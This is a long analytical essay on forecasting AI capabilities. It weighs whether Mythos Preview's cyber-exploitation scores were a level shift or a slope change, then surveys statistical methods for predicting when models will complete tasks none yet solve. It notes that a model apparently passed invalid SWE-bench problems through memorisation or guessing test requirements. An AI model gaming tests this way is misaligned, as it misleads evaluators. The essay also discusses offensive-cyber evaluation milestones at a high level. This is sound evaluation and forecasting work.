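Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend, but the intervals overlap, so the gap between them is less certain.

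*How good is Mythos?* had pooled a smaller set of cyber tests a month earlier and found a lead of only 0.75 months, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead at 1.4 months. The estimates differ for two main reasons. Some of the early tests used a weaker checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is for the stronger version that partners received. Many of the early tests were also nearly saturated, meaning that strong models scored close to the maximum, which hides differences between them.

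Epoch AI was able to add harder tests that had appeared since, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and these account for much of the seven months. They suit the question better, but because the hardest tests came out after the model, the index depends heavily on a few recent results. Some tests also required judgement to score. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws could be exploited as the test required, so Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%. It found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

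Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a step change in it is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may not reflect a step change in ability, because Anthropic had also promised its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

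Testing a model on code that has already been thoroughly checked helps separate its ability from spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. But a single project with few flaws left isn't enough to measure the model's ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

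Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test later compared models on the same targets, about 830 entry points in open-source software. Each model had to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 made at least some progress on 38.5% of the targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80%. Higher spending by customers cannot explain that gain, but these scores do not show how much of it Mythos Preview had already achieved.

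### The general index

*How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's general index using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark scores Anthropic had reported. The estimate was 160.4, or one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead of trend, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead.

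SWE-bench Verified shows how much a single flawed benchmark can mislead. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it, ten months ahead of trend. But OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were invalid, for example because the tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. A model that solved every valid problem and none of the known invalid ones would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed more than half of the known invalid problems, which suggests that it had memorised some solutions or guessed what the tests required. It was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a cleaner benchmark, though memorisation may have contributed to that score too.

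A lead of one or two months among all developers is compatible with a lead of five months over Anthropic's own line, because Anthropic had been behind. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a score of 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released a month later. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than three months of progress. Much of the jump on Anthropic's chart was therefore Anthropic catching up with a competitor.

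### The models released since

Later models can show whether the gap to the old trend line stayed the same, which would suggest a level shift, or grew, which would suggest a slope change.

The next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were on the old trend line. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, took Opus 4.7's position as confirmation that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger than the Opus models. In May, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Neither model affected the slope ratio, because Anthropic leaves out models that don't set a record. This makes the ratio a poor test of whether progress has returned to trend, since it excludes models that fall back to the old line.

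Mythos 5, in June, was a fairer test because it set a record. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 points and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9. Opus 5 followed in late July with 162.1. The table shows projections from Mythos Preview's score at the old rate of 13.6 points a year and at the rates implied by the two extreme slope ratios.

| Model | Reported score (95% interval) | Old rate | 1.86 times the old rate | 4.3 times the old rate |
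|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 161.3 | 163.3 | 169.0 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 162.9 | 166.4 | 176.2 |

The old rate predicts both scores best, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as on the old trend line "simply shifted up". METR also considered Mythos 5 roughly on trend after a limited test. But both intervals include the forecast at 1.86 times the old rate, so these scores cannot rule out a moderate change in slope.

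The true intervals are probably wider still. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because those samples overlap so much, the results for a simple average would vary only half as much as they would with a new set of benchmarks. Even with intervals twice as wide, Opus 5 would be too low on the index to fit the ratio of 4.3, so the most dramatic interpretation had failed by July.

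Opus 5 also weakened the explanation based on size. It was the first Opus model above the old line, by roughly five points, and came three months after Opus 4.7, which was almost on the line. Whatever had lifted Mythos Preview above the line was no longer limited to the larger class of models. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

METR's November investigation, which included three unreleased models, found a 1.9-fold speed-up. This agrees with the lowest of Anthropic's original ratios, the one calculated with the break at Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the summer, Anthropic had reasonably interpreted the public scores as a level shift, but the longer series favours a slope change that began before Mythos Preview.

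The general index had shown nothing similar by September. At that point, Epoch AI described the index's frontier as having advanced in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. By mid-November the highest score was 173. If scores had risen at 14 points a year from GPT-5.4's 160 in March, it would have been about 170. The difference equals about three months of progress at that rate, but it depends on which two models are compared, and Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as it adds data.

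Progress in exploit development continued after Mythos Preview without another leap of the same size. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks. These results fit a level shift that the Opus class reached a few months later, but nobody has yet fitted a new trend to enough models to rule out a steeper slope.

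| Measure | Lead of Mythos Preview | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | About 5 months over Anthropic's own trend | Slope change, probably starting in late 2025 |
| AISI's cyber time horizons | Clear, but too large for the tests to measure | Undecided |
| METR's software time horizons | None visible, with a very wide interval | Undecided |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, mainly exploit development | About 7 months (3 to 13) | Level shift, provisionally |
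| Vulnerability discovery | Unknown, because spending rose at the same time | Undecided |
| Epoch AI's general index | 1 to 2 months, possibly none | Undecided on a small level shift, with no slope change by September 2026 |

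## Forecasting a task that no system has yet completed

The measures used to judge Mythos Preview all had earlier scores to fit a trend to. In early 2026, anyone forecasting when a model would complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range had only zeros. A straight line through zeros stays at zero, an exponential cannot be fitted because zero has no logarithm, and a logistic curve fits equally well whether its rise is one year away or ten.

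Under the index formula, a score of zero on a task gives little information about when models will be able to complete it. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year, the slope α is 0.4, and testers run the current best model ten times. If the task's difficulty is 15 points above the model's ability, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, and all ten fail 98% of the time. If the gap is 60 points, all ten practically always fail. The testers would probably report 0/10 in both cases, but models would reach a 50% success rate after 15 months in the first and five years in the second.

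*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when every run has failed, the standard estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is zero for every k, although the true success rate may not be zero. A forecast therefore needs some other kind of evidence.

### Sampling until a success appears

The most direct remedy is to run far more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil, which generates answers to a problem and checks each one until r of them are correct, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. Sampling stopped after about 100,000 answers if fewer than r were correct. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose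 steadily with model size.

To extrapolate, they used the assumption behind the "mirage" argument, that loss falls as a power of model size. For a whole answer, this gives a success rate of p = exp(−c · N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln p) = ln c − α · ln N

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. The forecasts below come from fitting a separate curve to each problem.

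| Test | Actual rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, code series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| Programming problems, mixed series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emoji, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the smallest of the four. A simpler fit to the average score missed by 9 to 21%. These are still good forecasts of rates that would round to zero on most tests, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit.

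The formula failed on eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues showed that multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration, because if every step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits progress and growth slows relative to the formula. They suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that the one that improves fastest takes over as models grow. This explanation fitted the data well, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to predict anything.

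An estimate from a single success is rough. Suppose the success rate is estimated as 1/K, where K is the number of attempts up to and including the first success. If the true rate is one in 10,000, this estimate is about nine times too high on average, because an occasional early success produces a very large value. Waiting for more successes reduces this error but requires more attempts.

PassUntil works for short programs that a computer can check in seconds, but the compute needed for repeated attempts is the main obstacle to using it on long tasks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 100,000 attempts on an AISI range would take ten trillion tokens. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone can give a 25% success rate.

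### Multiplying milestones

Testers can instead divide a long task into parts. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in 2024, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it. The testers define milestones that the agent must pass in order, and start each run from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The success rate on the whole task is the product of the rates:

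P(task) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₂) · …

Suppose that a simulated attack has four milestones and that testers run the agent ten times on each.

| Milestone | Successes |
|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 6/10 |
| Obtain an administrator's password | 4/10 |
| Reach the control server | 5/10 |
| Take over the equipment | 1/10 |

The estimate is 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.1, or 1.2%. At that rate, ten complete attempts would all fail 89% of the time. If the four rates are correct, the standard deviation of the milestone estimate is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for an estimate from ten complete attempts. Højmark and colleagues proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance, as long as the milestones are necessary.

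The estimate is still imprecise. The exact 95% interval for one success in ten attempts is 0.3% to 45%, and that uncertainty alone means the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5%. If the agent had failed all ten attempts at the last milestone, the product would be zero again.

When an agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert choose its actions. At each step the agent generates several possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model gives them. The expert takes the highest-ranked action that looks useful. If that action is ranked i, the testers multiply the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Suppose the last milestone takes three steps and the expert picks the actions ranked first, third and first. The discount is 1/2 · 1/12 · 1/2, or 1/48. Multiplying this by the 12% chance of passing the first three milestones gives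 0.25% for the whole task.

This discount is too harsh because it at least halves the estimate at each step, even when every available action would work. An agent that always completes a task of ten trivial steps would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the expert-assisted estimates correlated little with actual success rates and were consistently too low.

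The milestone method did better, but only under strict conditions. The researchers chose ten tasks with a clear sequence of steps, mostly from a benchmark for general assistants, and ran OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 times on each complete task and 100 times on each milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result in the planned order, the actual success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the method consistently underestimated it.

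The method can underestimate an agent's success rate because agents find other routes. If the agent in the example could also take over the equipment without an administrator's password in 3% of attempts, its true success rate would be about 4.2%, more than three times the estimate. In a safety test, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. The method can also overestimate the rate, for example if a person prepares a tidier starting state than the agent would have left for itself.

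When an attacker can try repeatedly, knowing the success rate per attempt isn't enough to determine the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) showed that the risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones on each attempt. On average, it needs about 11,000 milestone attempts to finish if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 40 if it keeps its progress.

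They also calculated an upper limit on the chance of completing the task after ten failures at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, that chance is at most 1% for up to 169 milestone attempts if failures erase all progress, but only for up to 10 if they erase none. Both limits assume that the agent can complete the task only through these milestones and that it does no better in real use than from the prepared states. The test cannot check either assumption, and the results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that the first is often wrong.

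### Placing the task among solved ones

If testers can estimate a task's difficulty on the same scale as models' abilities, they can forecast when models will reach that difficulty. If the best models gain 12 points a year, a 12-point error in the difficulty estimate shifts the forecast date by a year.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive security work, placed 250 tasks and a set of agents on a single scale of difficulty and ability. It estimated that 66 tasks were above the ability of the strongest agent, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. But most of the information for such a scale comes from tasks that some agents solve and others don't. If every agent fails a task, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results equally well, so the difficulty estimate doesn't show how far the task is beyond current agents any more than a success rate of zero does.

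Researchers therefore try to estimate difficulty from the task itself. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted the difficulty of programming tasks from the problem description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. For a benchmark with no results, this method gives only a coarse first estimate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty may partly reflect strict grading or a barely feasible task, and neither necessarily becomes less of an obstacle as models improve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses no past results. It calculates the difficulty of number and letter sequences in bits, even for problems that no person or machine has solved. This works because the researchers generate the sequences by a known procedure, which nobody can do for a cyberattack.

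The time a skilled person needs is a cruder but more practical measure. AISI estimated that "The Last Ones" would take one 20 hours, and could have compared that with models' time horizons before any model finished the range. But tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to predict when models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

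Like Du and colleagues, they assumed a threshold E in the pre-training loss L. Below it, the score rises in a straight line:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

Here A, B, C, k and a are constants. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on datasets of different sizes, fitted the curve, and extrapolated it down to the few examples in a normal prompt. They fitted it to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, almost all of which scored at or near chance on four established tests, and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

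| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If developers increase training computation fourfold each year, these forecasts give about six months to a year of warning. For tasks that models can already partly do, OpenAI reported a successful forecast across a 1,000-fold increase in computation.

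Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 that large. Their criterion for success was also generous. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 units of loss, and on APPS the whole gap in loss between 70 and 325 billion parameters was only 0.15.

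Forecasting from fine-tuned models assumes that later models differ from earlier ones mainly in size and amount of training data. A new training technique, such as OpenAI's training for reasoning, breaks that assumption. Fine-tuning may also be less informative about long tasks that combine many skills, because a small set of examples cannot teach all those skills.

### How often small models predict large ones

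PassUntil and fine-tuning both rely on a regular relationship between a model's loss or size and its performance on a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no clear trend, was noisy, or improved suddenly.

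The relationship can also change with the setup. On a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved smoothly, while another group's got better and then worse. Both groups trained on the same text collection but used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to verify the relationship for each task in their own setting, but they can't do this for a task on which every model scores zero.

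Results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the learning curves of other models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. But it relies on a model's accuracy scores so far, which provide little information if they have all been zero.

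Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs of small models would acquire a skill by watching for internal changes known to precede it. In two blind tests, the prediction intervals contained the actual time in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs, with no false alarms. But in an artificial language where a single warning sign was also useful for something else, a rule based on that sign alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs of models that could not learn the skill. As with grokking, the forecaster has to know the mechanism behind a skill beforehand.

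A forecast that has worked well can fail when a new method appears. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to compare models' written answers and predicted the abilities of models released half a year later, but the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025.

### Counting failures with Laplace's rule

With no other evidence, a forecaster can still use the number of failures. In Laplace's rule of succession, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the probability of each p is proportional to p^s · (1 − p)^(n−s). The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under this distribution:

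P(next) = ∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp / ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1 and have the form ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!. Substituting and cancelling leaves:

P(next) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten failures, this estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%. If the ten failures were at the last milestone in the example above, the estimate for the whole task would be 0.12 · 1/12, or 1%, instead of zero.

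The forecast from Laplace's rule of succession depends on what counts as a trial. Before Mythos Preview, six models had made a total of 40 attempts at the range "The Last Ones", and all had failed. If each model is a trial, the chance that the next one completes the range is 1/8, or 12.5%. If each attempt is a trial, the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 1 − 41/51, or about 20%. If each year is a trial and the models had been failing for two years, the chance for the following year is 25%. None of these figures reflects that newer models are better, or that the best of the six had already completed half of the steps on average.

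Laplace's rule is also far too optimistic when there are few trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within the first year of research and 91% within ten years. It explains an alternative by the researcher Tom Davidson, who chose a more realistic starting probability from the history of other ambitious technologies. If f is the chance of success on the first trial and v sets how firmly the forecaster believes it, the chance after n failures is:

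P(next) = v / (v/f + n)

If f is 1% and v is 1, 100 failures lower the chance of success on the next trial from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. If v is 10, they lower it only to 1 in 110. Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 50% and v is 1. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge but nothing about how AI works. He also had to choose when to start counting failures. The failure of a language model from 2019 is almost no evidence about when a model will break into a simulated power plant.

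Davidson tried three kinds of trial for the arrival of AI that matches people in general:

| One trial is | Chance by 2036, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5 to 9% |
| A 1% increase in all research work done so far | 8% | 2 to 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a model | 15% | 2 to 25% |

The central estimates differ almost fourfold. If the largest training run grows fourfold in a year, that year contains about 139 computation trials but only one calendar trial. A forecaster who expects computation to drive progress therefore gets earlier dates from the same record of failures. Davidson acknowledges that the method ignores how close current systems are to success. For a single task, that is usually the most useful thing to know.

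### Arguing from what the task requires

Other forecasters start from the task instead of AI's past performance. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation predicts the speed of progress well on tasks AI can already do at least poorly, but misleads on tasks it can't do at all. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention answering questions, writing programs, creating images or mathematics, all of which were central to AI by 2025. He also criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% in ten years, because the estimate assumed that AI would keep affecting much the same tasks as today.

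For a task that people can do, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain shows it to be possible. He estimates that a person uses about 10^24 operations of computation by the age of 30, which the largest AI models had already exceeded. In his view, what AI developers lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and developers had so far spent between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between those limits, and that total spending will grow 1,000-fold, or by three powers of ten, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, the chance of finding the algorithm is:

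3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 to allow for errors in the model. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends mostly on the upper limit. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 50%. The evidence cannot show which limit is right, because 10^45 is a physical bound on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what it did use.

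Such arguments are also hard to score. If a forecast gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and it doesn't arrive, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, and the test can't be repeated. Erdil's examples include no failed forecasts from first principles, so they don't show that this approach has a better record. Forecasters could make it testable by predicting the order in which AI will master many specific tasks. Erdil makes a start on this and expects AI to reach human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in movement and perception, where evolution has given people very efficient algorithms.

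### Two benchmarks that began near zero

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. With the foundation's standard agent software, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

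In March there was no slope to extrapolate. By July there were two scores, and the forecast for early September depended on the scale. A straight line in percentage points gives about 40%, and one in log-odds gives about 65%. The log-odds forecast is very close to the actual score, but a line through two points can easily be right by luck. Reasoning from what the task requires would have been more useful in March, because people could solve every puzzle and a computer could score the answers. That would have justified expecting rapid progress at some point, but there would have been no way to tell whether it would take six months or three years.

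FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%. The average score was above zero from the start, but a forecaster looking at any one of the other 47 or so problems at launch would have seen only failures. Models solved nearly all the valid ones within 14 months.

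The later score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct solution scores zero. Before forecasting when AI will complete a task, it is therefore worth checking that a person can complete it and that the grader accepts a correct result.

Both cases show that a benchmark score can rise from near zero to very high within months. They can't show how often this happens, since benchmarks that stay near zero attract less attention. A fair estimate would require listing benchmarks while all of them were still near zero, then recording how long each took to reach 50% and which never did.

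## Forecasting from a short trend

Once a benchmark has a few scores above zero, a forecaster can fit a trend to them. But three to fifteen scores give very little indication of how far the forecast is likely to miss. Forecasters therefore try several possible curves and use information from outside the series, such as the errors of past forecasts for other technologies, scores on other benchmarks, and facts about what drives the trend.

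### Borrowing errors from other technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the yearly costs of 53 improving technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This kind of test is called a hindcast.

They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

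y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest value plus t times the estimated drift. It can miss for two reasons. The t shocks still to come each add K² to the variance, or t · K² in total. The drift also has an error, because the forecaster estimates it from only m past changes. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies it by t². The variance of the forecast error is therefore:

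K² · (t + t²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead, this is 10 · K² with five past changes and 6.25 · K² with 20. Four times as much history makes the typical error only about a fifth smaller, because more history doesn't reduce the error from future shocks.

A short history creates another problem because the forecaster also has to estimate K from it. Relative to the estimated K², the average squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the two results to 20 and about 7. Four scores give only three changes, which makes the factor infinite. This is the main reason to borrow an estimate of K from other series.

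In 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using five past changes, errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. The hindcasts spanned several sudden changes of trend, so the measured errors already include the effect of such breaks, at the rate they occurred in the sample.

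These errors are hard to apply to AI because AI has improved much faster. With DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much each year as the year before. METR estimates that AI's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 6.9-fold growth a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to that relationship. For a one-year forecast based on METR's 2.7 years of scores, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the power law implies that the forecast could miss by a factor of 6.5 in either direction at 95% confidence, and the straight line implies a factor of 30. Neither fit includes a technology that improved as fast as AI, but even a factor of 6.5 is much larger than the error in a single METR score.

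Forecasting from a fitted line means assuming that the latest model's lead over the line will disappear, because the forecast starts on the line. A random walk forecast starts from the latest score, which means assuming that the lead will last, as in a level shift. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods. On Anthropic's capability index, a random walk starting from Mythos Preview would have predicted Mythos 5's score well, while the fitted line would have done better for Opus 4.7. AI scores also contain more measurement error than most prices, and a random walk carries a lucky score into every later forecast. Starting somewhere between the line and the latest score is a reasonable compromise.

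### Which curves forecast best

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas would have predicted past costs for 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls exponentially over time, was nearly as accurate. Forecast accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies.

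Nagy and colleagues dropped one formula, which combined time and production, from their comparison because it fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors. Another formula with an extra parameter made worse long-range forecasts. Both results support using few parameters when data are short. But none of the formulas was S-shaped or superexponential, so the study can't settle the disputes about those curves in AI.

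Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If total production is e^(gt) and cost is production to the power −w, then:

cost = (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt)

Wright's law relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production. When production grows exponentially, the law predicts that cost will fall exponentially over time, as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Trends in AI capability are also hard to tell apart. While training computation grows exponentially, a trend plotted against computation and one plotted against time fit equally well. Their forecasts differ only if the growth in computation changes, and past scores can't show which forecast would then be right.

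### Borrowing data from other benchmarks

A new benchmark may have scores for only a handful of models, but those models usually have scores elsewhere. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used these to forecast in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the general ability of record-setting models over time. They then fitted a logistic curve that converts general ability into a score on the target benchmark:

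ability = c · date + d

score = σ(e · ability + f)

Here c, d, e and f are constants. The second step can use every model, including those that never set a record, because models with the same ability should get about the same score.

They compared two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains most of the variation between models. They also tried using training computation instead of the date, and skipping the middle step. They tested all six methods by hindcasting the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

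| Middle step | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that started from the date did better when they used a general measure as an intermediate step. But some of the hindcasts covered only two months, and few models in each group set records, so the ranking is uncertain. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo rating because it was available for nearly all leading models.

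In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The forecast was 54% with the paper's own simple agent, which allowed 50 messages per task, and 87% with the best available agent software. The 54% forecast can be checked fairly only with the same simple agent. The 87% forecast was probably a little high, since Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The paper also forecast that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026.

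The benchmark's invalid problems make this success harder to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, although a model that solved only the valid problems would score no more than 83.6%. They correctly predicted the published score, but part of that score may reflect memorised answers.

Borrowed data also help less with the second step, which requires scores on the target benchmark itself. With results for eight models on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the forecast was that AI would match experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

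### Averaging over curves

When several curves fit equally well, a forecaster can give each a weight and average their probability distributions:

P(y) = w₁ · P₁(y) + w₂ · P₂(y) + w₃ · P₃(y)

The result is called a mixture. It is wider than an average of the separate intervals, because it includes the differences between the curves as well as the error around each one.

The three curves fitted earlier to METR's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. Suppose that we give the exponential a weight of 60%, the straight line in minutes 30% and the quadratic 10%. To isolate the effect of mixing, suppose also that each curve's forecast has a 95% interval of a factor of two in each direction at both dates. (The real error would grow with time.)

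| Forecast | 95% interval for February 2026 | 95% interval for February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential alone | 4.7 to 19 hours | 46 to 183 hours |
| All three curves | 3.6 to 17 hours | 36 minutes to 169 hours |
| Without the quadratic | 3.8 to 18 hours | 7 to 172 hours |

For the first date, mixing the curves barely changes the interval, since their forecasts still nearly agree. A year later, the top of the interval is about 280 times the bottom, compared with four times for the exponential alone. Most of that width comes from the quadratic, which fits best but gives the least plausible forecast. It has a weight of only 10%, but if we reject it because the best models have no reason to get worse, the lower end rises from 36 minutes to seven hours.

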